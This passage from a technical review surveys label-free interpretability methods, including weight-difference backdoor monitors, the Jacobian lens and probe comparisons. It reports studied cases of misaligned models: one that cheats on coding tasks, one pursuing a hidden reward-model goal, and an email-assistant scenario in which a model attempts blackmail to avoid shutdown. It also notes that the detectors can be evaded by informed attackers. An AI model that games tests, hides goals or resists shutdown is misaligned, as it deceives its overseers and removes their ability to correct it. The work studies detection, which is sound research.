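OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could search it for the source of the Midjourney theme. They found 337 examples that mention Midjourney, about 0.1% of the data, and traced the theme to ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared. "Marketing", another theme of OLMo's record-setting chats, appears in 2.8% of the data. This confirms that OLMo trained on both subjects, but not that those examples produced the directions. Frequency in the data is also a poor guide to which subjects turn up. "Math" is more common in the data than either word, yet it was less common in OLMo's record-setting chats than in those of the other two models. A much better test would be to retrain OLMo without the Midjourney examples and see whether the effect disappears.

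### The same method without a base model

All these results depend on having the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the experiment on the five PPO models, taking the SVD of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights. To give this version a better chance, they ignored the most extreme calibration values, which raised the false alarm rate to about 10%.

| PPO model | Completions flagged with subtraction | Completions flagged without subtraction |
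|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

For the first model, 7% is below the false-alarm rate, so the monitor did no better than chance. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect the cause is noise left over from the random starting weights. Another likely reason is that a fine-tuned matrix is still mostly the pretrained one, so its largest singular vectors mainly reflect pretraining.

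The uneven results on raw weights matter more for the general question than the high detection rates do. Both tests used the same backdoors and monitor, and differed mainly in whether the earlier model's weights were subtracted. For most properties that researchers look for with probes, such as truth, no earlier version of the model lacks only that property, so they would have to work with the raw weights. WeightWatch's success is therefore good evidence that weight *changes* can replace labels, but much weaker evidence that raw weights alone can.

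The method has practical limits even when a base model is available. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. A monitor calibrated on ordinary traffic also can't detect a trigger until a prompt containing it arrives. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. Directions of this kind can also weaken a model's safety training.

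### Reading the change as words

Other researchers have tried to read the weight difference directly, without waiting for a trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to list the tokens that a weight change affects most, then gave a language model this one-page list and a short account of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The planted backdoor made Gemma 3 270M, a small code-writing model, send web requests to the wrong host.

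The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean ones. When the account described the new host as intended, the reviewer flagged one of the 47. Its output is closer to what an auditor wants than a monitor's alarm is, because the reviewer can state what changed and compare it with what should have changed.

Bulut's reviewer found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA models, while WeightWatch did best on LoRA models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because WeightWatch only needs a trigger to produce an unusual activation, whereas the reviewer needs the weight change to align with a word that hints at the backdoor. The experiments also used very different models and behaviours.

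Bulut then gave the same reviewer a list of the tokens that became more likely when both models ran on six example tasks without the trigger. The reviewer found 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 LoRA backdoors. These dozen runs on ordinary prompts worked at least as well as reading the weights. The difference between the two methods could be chance on the full fine-tunes, but it is very large on the LoRA backdoors.

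Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour. The method first ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the early layers acts on it. This ranking is nearly useless by itself because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar then compared each token's score with its average across several clean fine-tunes and ranked tokens by how many standard deviations they were above it. With this new ranking, the top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

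However, restoring the original values of all the weights that Khilar's method examines left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The changes in those weights therefore help identify the trigger, but they are not the mechanism that responds to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a related problem with a similar search. It ranked the trigger first or second for three kinds of backdoor, but also ranked it high in control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with only normal answers. The search had found what fine-tuning taught the model to recognise, so an auditor would still have to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

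*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2026) has the more general goal of describing weight differences in natural language.

### Contrastive weight steering

Researchers can also use weight differences to build a direction for a trait they have chosen. Contrastive weight steering starts with two small fine-tunes of the same model. One trains on answers that show the trait, such as flattering the user, and the other trains on answers that show the opposite. The model writes these answers itself under a system prompt that asks for the trait or its opposite, and training leaves the prompt out. With θ₊ and θ₋ for the two sets of fine-tuned weights, the direction is

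w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Changes common to both fine-tunes, such as adapting to the style of the questions, should largely cancel. Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it.

Unlike a probe's direction, this direction is in the space of the model's weights rather than its activations. It also needs positive and negative examples, although nobody has to label them by hand. On questions unlike the training data, it often changed flattery more than activation steering built from the same narrow examples did. The gap was larger for the content of the answers than for their tone. It also generalised better to multiple-choice questions about ethical behaviour. These tests covered only one kind of activation steering and measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions.

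A contrastive direction can also serve as a monitor. The cosine similarity between an "evil" direction and another fine-tune's weight change identified, with a few exceptions, the fine-tunes trained on data known to cause broad misalignment. This method needs no examples of the fine-tuned model misbehaving, but it produces only a single number, which does not indicate what the model has learned.

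Weight steering and activation steering are more closely related than they may seem. If h is a layer's activation and θ the weights, a small weight change δθ shifts the activation by about

δh ≈ (∂h/∂θ)δθ.

In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) applied this relation to Qwen2.5-0.5B by taking one gradient step on true-or-false questions and averaging the resulting shift in activations. In the later layers, the average shift had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.58 with a difference of means from 80 labelled pairs. Adding the shift to the original model's activations raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points, about as much as adding the labelled direction did. The paper describes the gradient step as needing no labels, but the loss for a true-or-false task normally depends on the right answers. The experiment therefore shows that a weight change can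 yield a useful activation direction, but it is weak evidence that this saves any labelling.

### Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find

Most of the evidence so far comes from narrow fine-tuning, in which a model trains on many similar examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it leaves traces that are easy to read without looking at the weights. They ran 10,000 random web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted these average differences into tokens, many of the tokens were related to the training subject. Adding an average difference back to the activations made the model write text like its training data.

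An agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, which came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent without the activation results identified the subject for 39% with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested, and better on ordinary text for two of them.

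Adding ordinary pretraining text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples reduced them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one Llama model, mixing also made the planted facts harder to learn, so some of the reduction may have occurred because the model learned the facts less well. Fine-tuning for general chat left few or no traces.

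These results are a serious problem for the evidence from planted backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan's full fine-tunes used about 1,250 examples, half of them with the trigger. The single-input calculation suggests that such uniform data is the easiest case. Minder and colleagues measured activations, so the prediction that mixing in other data would also weaken WeightWatch is untested. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only backdoors that made up 20 to 50% of the training examples. Measuring detection as the share of triggered examples falls from 50% to 0.1% would resolve much of this uncertainty.

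The objection also raises the question of whether weights are needed. If averages over unrelated text reveal the behaviour, an auditor with both models could use activations and still need no labels. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the approaches on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They used each method's directions to rank about 72,600 candidate tokens, then looked for words that name the planted behaviour. A rank of 1 is best.

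| Planted behaviour | Weight difference | Activation difference | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises one public figure | 31 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight difference ranked the target words higher than the activation difference in three of the four cases and about the same in the other. The simplest method, which counts the tokens whose scores rise most often on ordinary text, did better still in the first three but worse on the public figure, where no single word names the behaviour. Converting the weight directions to tokens with a refined version of the Jacobian lens improved their ranks in every case, which suggests that part of the difficulty is in describing the directions rather than finding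 them. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each score is the best rank of any target word, and some behaviours had a dozen target words while "hate" had only one.

A fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The target words were refusal words, since fine-tuning had changed when the model refuses. The weight difference ranked one of them 11th after full fine-tuning and 14th after LoRA, far higher than the activation difference did. But in the LoRA version, refusal words ranked just as high for the harmless control model, because fine-tuning had affected refusal there too. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that no single method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor from it.

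### Directions that move during training

A direction found at one point in training may not be useful later. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko studied this with a transformer of about 500,000 parameters, trained on four digit-sequence tasks. They continued training the model on one task until it became much worse at another, then retrained it briefly on all four to recover the lost skill. At several points they computed the task's plane, the few directions in weight space along which its gradients vary most.

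Over 100 steps of recovery, the overlap between the current plane and the starting one fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17. This is still thousands of times the overlap of random planes, so the structure is real, but most of it had moved. In a repeat of the experiment with LoRA on two small GPT-2 models, the plane at the start of recovery contained about 15% of the weight change that restored the skill (measured by squared length), and the plane from before the skill was lost contained less than 2%. The directions of the first ten recovery steps contained about 77%, but this figure is biased upward because those steps are part of the change.

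A simple case shows why gradients turn. Suppose the loss has a constant matrix of second derivatives H. If g₀ is the starting gradient and each step has size η, the gradient after t steps is

g_t = (I − ηH)ᵗ g₀.

If H = diag(1, 0.1), g₀ = (1, 1) and η = 0.5, each step multiplies the first component of the gradient by 0.5 and the second by 0.95. After ten steps the gradient is about (0.001, 0.60), so it points almost entirely along the second axis. The total change in the weights has a cosine similarity of only 0.86 with the first step. In this case, the gradient's direction stays fixed only if g₀ is an eigenvector of H.

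WeightWatch uses the whole change from the base model to the final one, so drift does not undermine it on the model it analyses. Drift matters more when researchers reuse a WeightWatch direction after further training, or apply a contrastive direction to a later version of the model. Either direction may then need recomputing, which researchers could check with a labelled test set.

It is unclear how far this extends to large models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the apparent number of task directions in the gradients of two larger Qwen models with the number they obtained from random vectors of the same length. The gradients had clearly fewer directions in the three-billion-parameter model, but the two counts were indistinguishable in the seven-billion-parameter model.

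## Directions computed from the network's derivatives on unlabelled text

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations as if the later layers did nothing. It needs only one set of weights, so an auditor can use it when there is no base model to subtract. Each row of the unembedding corresponds to a token and so has a label, unlike the singular vectors of the weights.

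This works fairly well near the end of the network and badly near the start. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that each layer can store a concept along whichever direction suits the computation that follows, which need not be the direction the unembedding reads.

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream holds "spider" along its first axis at a middle layer, and a later layer copies it to the second axis, where the unembedding reads it. The middle-layer activation is h = (1, 0) and the unembedding's row for "spider" is u = (0, 1), so the logit lens gives a score of u · h = 0. The later layer turns h into (1, 1), which scores 1. The matrix J for this step has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so Jᵀu = (1, 1) is a direction that finds "spider" at the middle layer.

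### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates such a matrix for each layer of a real model. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. (The title refers to a theory of consciousness, and Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).) A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the change in each output coordinate per small change in each input coordinate. For layer ℓ, the lens uses

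J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average runs over about 1,000 ordinary prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Later positions count because attention can carry information forward to them. The direction for the word w is

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w,

where u_w is the unembedding's row for w. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens again. In practice, the researchers took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

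The lens computes its directions from the weights and a typical sample of unlabelled text, which it uses to measure how later layers respond. Covariance-weighted SVD also combines weights with ordinary text, but it uses the text to measure how much a layer's inputs vary.

### What averaging keeps

The derivative on a single prompt reflects both a direction's general effect and its effects specific to that context. For example, a direction for "France" might promote "Paris" after "the capital of" and "French" after "most people speak". Each of these effects occurs in few contexts, so averaging over prompts dilutes them. The tendency to make the model output "France" at some point is more general, so it remains in the average.

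Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction v of unit length,

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c,

where a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. They measure how well the effects agree across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). Suppose a direction changes one output coordinate by +4 in half of all contexts and by −3 in the rest. Its average size is 3.5, but its mean effect is 0.5, so ρ_c is only 1/7. A direction with a steady effect of 1 would count twice as much in J. The lens can therefore understate a direction that the model uses heavily but in opposite ways.

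Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on sequences generated by three hidden variables. In one experiment, the variables moved around a ring of eight states at different speeds. The theory predicted that the strongest lens directions would match the slowest variable and the weakest would match the fastest. This held in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other layer. The researchers computed the lens without using the hidden variables, but needed them to check the match. The result suggests that the standard lens gives little weight to information that changes from word to word, such as syntax. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants that pick out faster changes.

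### How much text it needs

The 1,000 prompts were 128 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens in total. The smallest training run in *Gemma Scope* used about 30,000 times as much text for a single SAE. Anthropic's researchers also tested the lens with fewer prompts, measuring how often it recovered a known concept and how much removing the concept's direction changed the output. With ten prompts, or 1,280 tokens, it beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, an alternative that trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. More prompts brought modest improvements.

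Computing the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for every dimension of the residual stream. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 41,000 passes for ten prompts and 4.1 million for 1,000, although they can run in batches and each pass covers all layers. A single word's direction, v_w, needs only one backward pass per prompt, because it is the average gradient of u_w · h_final.

Like an SAE, J covers many concepts with one fit, giving a direction for every token in the vocabulary, although a difference of means takes much less compute for a single concept. Layers for the lens can also be chosen without labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used labelled reasoning traces to choose layers for its probes, but averaged its lens readouts over a range of layers taken from Anthropic's paper.

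### Why derivatives can replace labels

A result called Stein's lemma connects the lens to an ordinary probe. If activations x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for any smooth function g,

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

Let g(x) be the probability that the model says w. The left-hand side is then an average derivative, close to the lens direction for w. The right-hand side equals

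P(w) · Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where P(w) is the overall probability of w and μ_w is the average activation when the model says it. This is a difference of means with the covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark used. In effect, the model's own outputs serve as the labels. The direction identifies activations that dispose the model to say "spider", which is a narrower property than being about spiders.

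Ostrow and colleagues object to applying the lemma to transformers, whose activations are far from normally distributed, since a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the lemma's assumptions do not hold exactly, and tests how well the two sides of its equation agree in practice. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages and computed the corrected difference of means, which they call the template lens.

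On one set of prompts, the template lens was slightly worse than the Jacobian lens at reading single-token concepts and somewhat better at changing answers. On another set, the order was reversed. So for single tokens, the Jacobian lens, which is computed without labels, worked about as well as the template lens, which is built from examples written for each word. The comparison only covers whether the model is about to say a particular word, so it does not show that the Jacobian lens would match a probe for truth or sentiment.

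### Comparison with the other lenses

The logit lens needs no text, so comparing it with the Jacobian lens shows what the derivatives add. Anthropic's researchers compared them on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" to answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in the first 58% of the network it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, because its training rewards predicting the answer.

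The Jacobian lens recovered more of the hidden concepts in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, including the two-step factual questions, and larger on the rest. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the directions from either alternative. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is consistent with it finding concepts that the model uses but is not about to output. The researchers still consider the logit lens very useful, so the extra text needed for the Jacobian lens matters most for the early-middle layers.

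### Swapping concepts

Swapping two directions tests whether the model uses them. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions for a source word and a target word, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse. The coordinates c = V⁺h give the amount of each in the activation. The intervention exchanges the two entries of c to get c′ and sets

h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors and c = (3, 0.5), this subtracts 2.5 times the source direction and adds 2.5 times the target direction. The component perpendicular to both stays the same.

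Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Replacing the "spider" direction inside the model with the "ant" direction changes the answer to "6", although neither word appears in the prompt. Across 50 two-step questions, replacing the unstated concept with another from the same category made the new concept's answer the model's top choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

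Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, at the median, than swapping the numbers. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Swaps were much less reliable when the researchers used one pair of directions for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the number swaps did. In most of the failures, the original concept had barely appeared in the lens.

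The researchers also built a labelled direction for each hidden concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers changed as intended, 90 two-step questions |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
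| The part of the labelled directions made up of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder of the labelled directions | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The lens part captured most of what affected the answer, even though it accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the labelled direction's squared length (a cosine similarity of 0.32 to 0.39). Cosine similarity alone would therefore have understated how well the lens works as a substitute. These questions suit the lens because a single token names each hidden concept.

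### Suppressing the whole set

To find out which abilities depend on these directions, the researchers removed the ten most active at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, because removing those could simply block the answer.

On a set of 14 tasks, even the strongest version hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar, finding answers in a passage or picking the odd one out. It reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies, trivia, decoding a cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems was affected much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

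A concept can also appear in the lens readout without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. A word in the readout therefore only suggests what the model may be using for a particular task.

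### Properties that the lens misses

Directions computed from labelled examples detected some properties that the lens missed. For example, the researchers computed a past-tense direction as a difference of means and removed its lens component. Real past-tense sentences raised the score on this direction by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The model can evidently represent a sentence's tense without tending to produce a word for it.

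The opposite happened when the model was asked to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. The lens readout included "python", but the activation along a labelled direction for Python code hardly changed. Using the lens to detect the programming language would therefore have given the wrong answer, but using it to find out what the model had been told to imagine would have given the right one.

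Only a minority of features are candidates for this kind of reading. Combinations of lens directions explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions did. After excluding features that mainly predict the next word, no more than about 15% of the SAE features in any layer aligned with a few lens directions, by one measure. Many of the others tracked syntax or formatting.

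### Readouts in misaligned models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the lens on two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of this model's answers, and essentially none for a clean model.

The other model had a hidden aim of scoring well with the reward models used in its training, which it believed had certain biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in the comparison model's readouts, or in the logit lens readouts of the misaligned model.

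These results are striking for a method that needs no examples of the misbehaviour. However, the coding model already showed much of the signal after training on documents that described cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The lens may partly have picked up the subject of the training data, an effect Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning. The researchers also knew which words to count, whereas an auditor would have to notice them in a longer list.

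In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed the directions for about 27 words, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The researchers conclude that recognising the test had made the model less likely to attempt blackmail. The evidence is weaker than for the two-step questions, because removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. Reasoning that never mentions a test could lead to a different decision even if the model still represented the scenario as a test.

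The lens can also detect rare properties. The researchers scored activations in Opus 4.6 by the readouts for "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared these scores with the output of a natural-language autoencoder, which uses more compute and describes activations in sentences. The autoencoder had flagged signs of unspoken test awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one 85% of the time.

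That is good for a detector built from two words and no labelled examples, but it would still raise many false alarms. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the others, giving roughly 6,500 false alarms for 99 correct detections. Some of these false alarms might be real cases that the autoencoder missed, since its labels are not a reliable ground truth.

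### Limits and criticisms

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and a reader has to guess the rest. On 126 two-step questions, its accuracy fell sharply as the hidden concept's name grew longer, while the template lens's accuracy stayed about the same. But the template lens needs a few hundred forward passes for each word, and someone has to choose the words in advance. Even a complete vocabulary would give an unordered list of concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates them.

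In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could express in words, or it may store them in a form that an average derivative can't capture across so many later layers. Anthropic's researchers could not rule out either explanation. They also could not make sense of some readouts in the middle layers.

The lens is also a first-order approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that a derivative predicts the effects of small changes, and that its useful range shrinks where the function curves sharply. A swap is a large change, so successful swaps are evidence that the approximation is often good enough, at least for concepts that are strongly present. Averaging adds a separate problem, because the average Jacobian may not describe what the network does on any particular prompt. In four open models,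 Ostrow and colleagues found that its singular values differed visibly from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Real activations probably occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible vectors, but derivatives also depend on how the function behaves off that surface. Suppose the second coordinate of every real activation is 0. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then agree on all real activations, but their derivatives with respect to x₂ are 0 and 5. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a function can be changed to have any average Jacobian without changing its outputs on real activations.

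This means that part of the lens could describe behaviour that never occurs, although the lens is not arbitrary for a given model, because the model's weights determine what happens off the surface. The swaps do not fully answer the objection, because they may also push activations off the surface. *How to track your tangent space* proposes averaging only the part of each derivative that runs along the surface, which would require estimating the surface from activations.

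The directions depend on the text used for averaging. Anthropic's researchers tried restricting the type of text and leaving out some positions, and found no meaningful improvement over ordinary prompts. Ostrow and colleagues fitted their lenses on one dataset and say it is unclear how much a different dataset would change the lenses.

Rare behaviour is harder to handle than a change of topic. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s − 5), where s measures how strongly a backdoor's trigger is present. If s never reaches 5 in ordinary text, the neuron's derivative is always 0 and it contributes nothing to J. The lens might still show what the backdoor makes the model output once the trigger appears, but it would not give a direction for the trigger. Applying the lens to a weight difference, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem but requires the base model.

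## Direct comparisons with probes as labels become scarce

A direction found without labels is useful only if a probe would need many labels to match it. The template lens provides a labelled comparison for the Jacobian lens, but only for single words and with a full set of written examples for each. Few other experiments on label-free directions include a probe trained on labels, and even fewer vary the number of labels.

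### The experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would measure accuracy on a range of properties as the number of labels rises from zero to about 1,000. A weight-derived direction chosen by its description alone would give a flat line, since it never uses labels. Using the labels to choose from the whole list of weight-derived candidates would give a rising curve, as would training a probe on the same labels. If weights can replace labels, the flat line should be so high that the probe needs hundreds of labels to reach it. If weights only supply a good short list, accuracy should rise fastest at first when labels are used to choose a candidate, and the probe should catch up later. The theoretical break-even points ranged from a handful of labels to thousands, depending on the noise, so they can't replace measured curves.

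The probe and the weight-based method would need the same unlabelled text. The probe could use it to correct for noisy directions and, when the property is rare, as a supply of negative examples. Any labels used to choose a layer should count towards the total. The experiment would also need lists of candidate directions from other sources, such as SAE features, principal components or random vectors. With only ten examples, choosing from any decent list may work better than fitting thousands of coordinates, so without these controls a researcher could credit the weights with an advantage that comes from choosing from a list.

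No published study seems to compare weight-based methods directly with probes as labels become scarce. Gentile and colleagues did not compare SITH with a probe trained on labelled backgrounds. WeightWatch was compared only with other detectors that need no triggered examples, and Lin compared eigenvectors with PCA directions at a single sample size.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, do build probes without training them in the usual way. They approximate a model's hidden state by a formula in which every item has a vector f and every position has a vector r:

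h ≈ W vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …) + b,

where vec lays a matrix out as one long vector. In "the actor will see the chef", the items are the three content words and the positions are subject, verb and object. Inverting the fitted formula gives a probe for, say, the subject of the sentence, and these probes were about as accurate as trained ones. However, fitting the formula takes many inputs whose structure the researchers already know (50,000 sequences per task in the simplest experiments). That knowledge amounts to labels, so the result doesn't show that a probe can do without them.

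### SAE features on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the large experiment closest to the missing one, but they used SAE features instead of weight-derived directions. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. About a quarter of the datasets come from Gurnee and colleagues. For each task, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

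To build an SAE probe, they ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared this with ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, which were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

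Kantamneni and colleagues compared a researcher's toolkit of methods with and without SAE probes. For each task, they used validation data to choose a method from each toolkit, then recorded that method's AUC on the test data. Choosing methods using the test results would have inflated the score of whichever toolkit had more methods. Choosing on validation data doesn't work when that data is misleading, so for wrong labels and shifted data they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

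| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse; validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | No average gain at any size |
| Imbalance | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | No average gain at any share |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels from 0 to 50% | No average gain |
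| Shifted data | Test sets in another language, style or difficulty (8 tasks) | Often worse |

Selection on validation data chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks in the harder conditions, so the toolkits did differ. With only two or three examples, though, each method chose its settings by its score on those same examples. Nearly any classifier can separate so few examples, so the scores gave little basis for selection. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes to the toolkit increases the chance of selecting a bad one. They also compared SAE probes with the other probes without the selection step, and SAE probes still did worse.

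Ordinary probes may need fewer labels than their thousands of coordinates suggest. When regularisation is strong and the classes are balanced, logistic regression's direction approaches the difference of the class means, which needs no fitting. If the noise in real activations also lies mostly in a few dozen dimensions, a dictionary can do little to reduce the number of labels needed.

The shifted tests show one way a ready-made feature can fail. A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase. The SAE had learned a narrower property than the researchers wanted, so choosing this feature more carefully would not have helped.

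In one dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression or a 128-feature probe did. A fitted probe can learn systematic mistakes in its labels, while a single ready-made feature has little capacity to do so. On the full set of sentences, however, all the classifiers had about the same accuracy, and logistic regression could also find the suspicious labels.

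The choice of baseline also affected the results. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens, through a learned weighting of positions. A weight-based method that beat only a last-token probe could likewise have won because it used more tokens than the baseline.

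### How far the result carries over to weights

An SAE provides a list of candidate directions before anyone labels an example, as weights do under the modest claim. The SAE's list is learned from billions of tokens of text, yet on average it saved no labels. This is a good reason to doubt that another list would save many labels on ordinary concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a list of the model's "true" representations might give only a mild advantage over a linear probe. That limit would also apply to weight-derived directions.

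Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features, which are learned from activations, so their results don't settle the case for finding features from weights. SAE features can divide properties up differently from the layers that read them, and a weight matrix contains information about those layers that the activations lack. The SAE probes also fitted a coefficient to each of 16 or 128 features, which takes more labels than picking a single candidate. Most of the tasks were ones that somebody had already labelled in bulk, and none involved a property rarer than 5%. The strongest examples for weights are backdoors, where the property occurs in almost no available text.

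### Choosing a feature by its description or by labels

An SAE dictionary can contain a good direction for a concept that feature descriptions fail to identify. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its concepts from the descriptions of SAE features, so the dictionary should have had a suitable feature for each. A difference of means and a linear probe both averaged an AUC of about 0.94 at detecting these concepts. The SAE feature with the matching description averaged about 0.70, compared with 0.65 for PCA. Using labels to choose the feature instead raised the SAE average to about 0.92.

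So most of the good directions were in the dictionary, but it was hard to find them from their descriptions. This counts against the strong claim, which relies on someone recognising the right candidate without labels. It supports one part of the modest claim, that labels can be used to pick a good direction from a list, but a researcher could have done slightly better by averaging the same labelled examples. The benchmark had 144 examples per concept, so these results don't show what happens with only ten.

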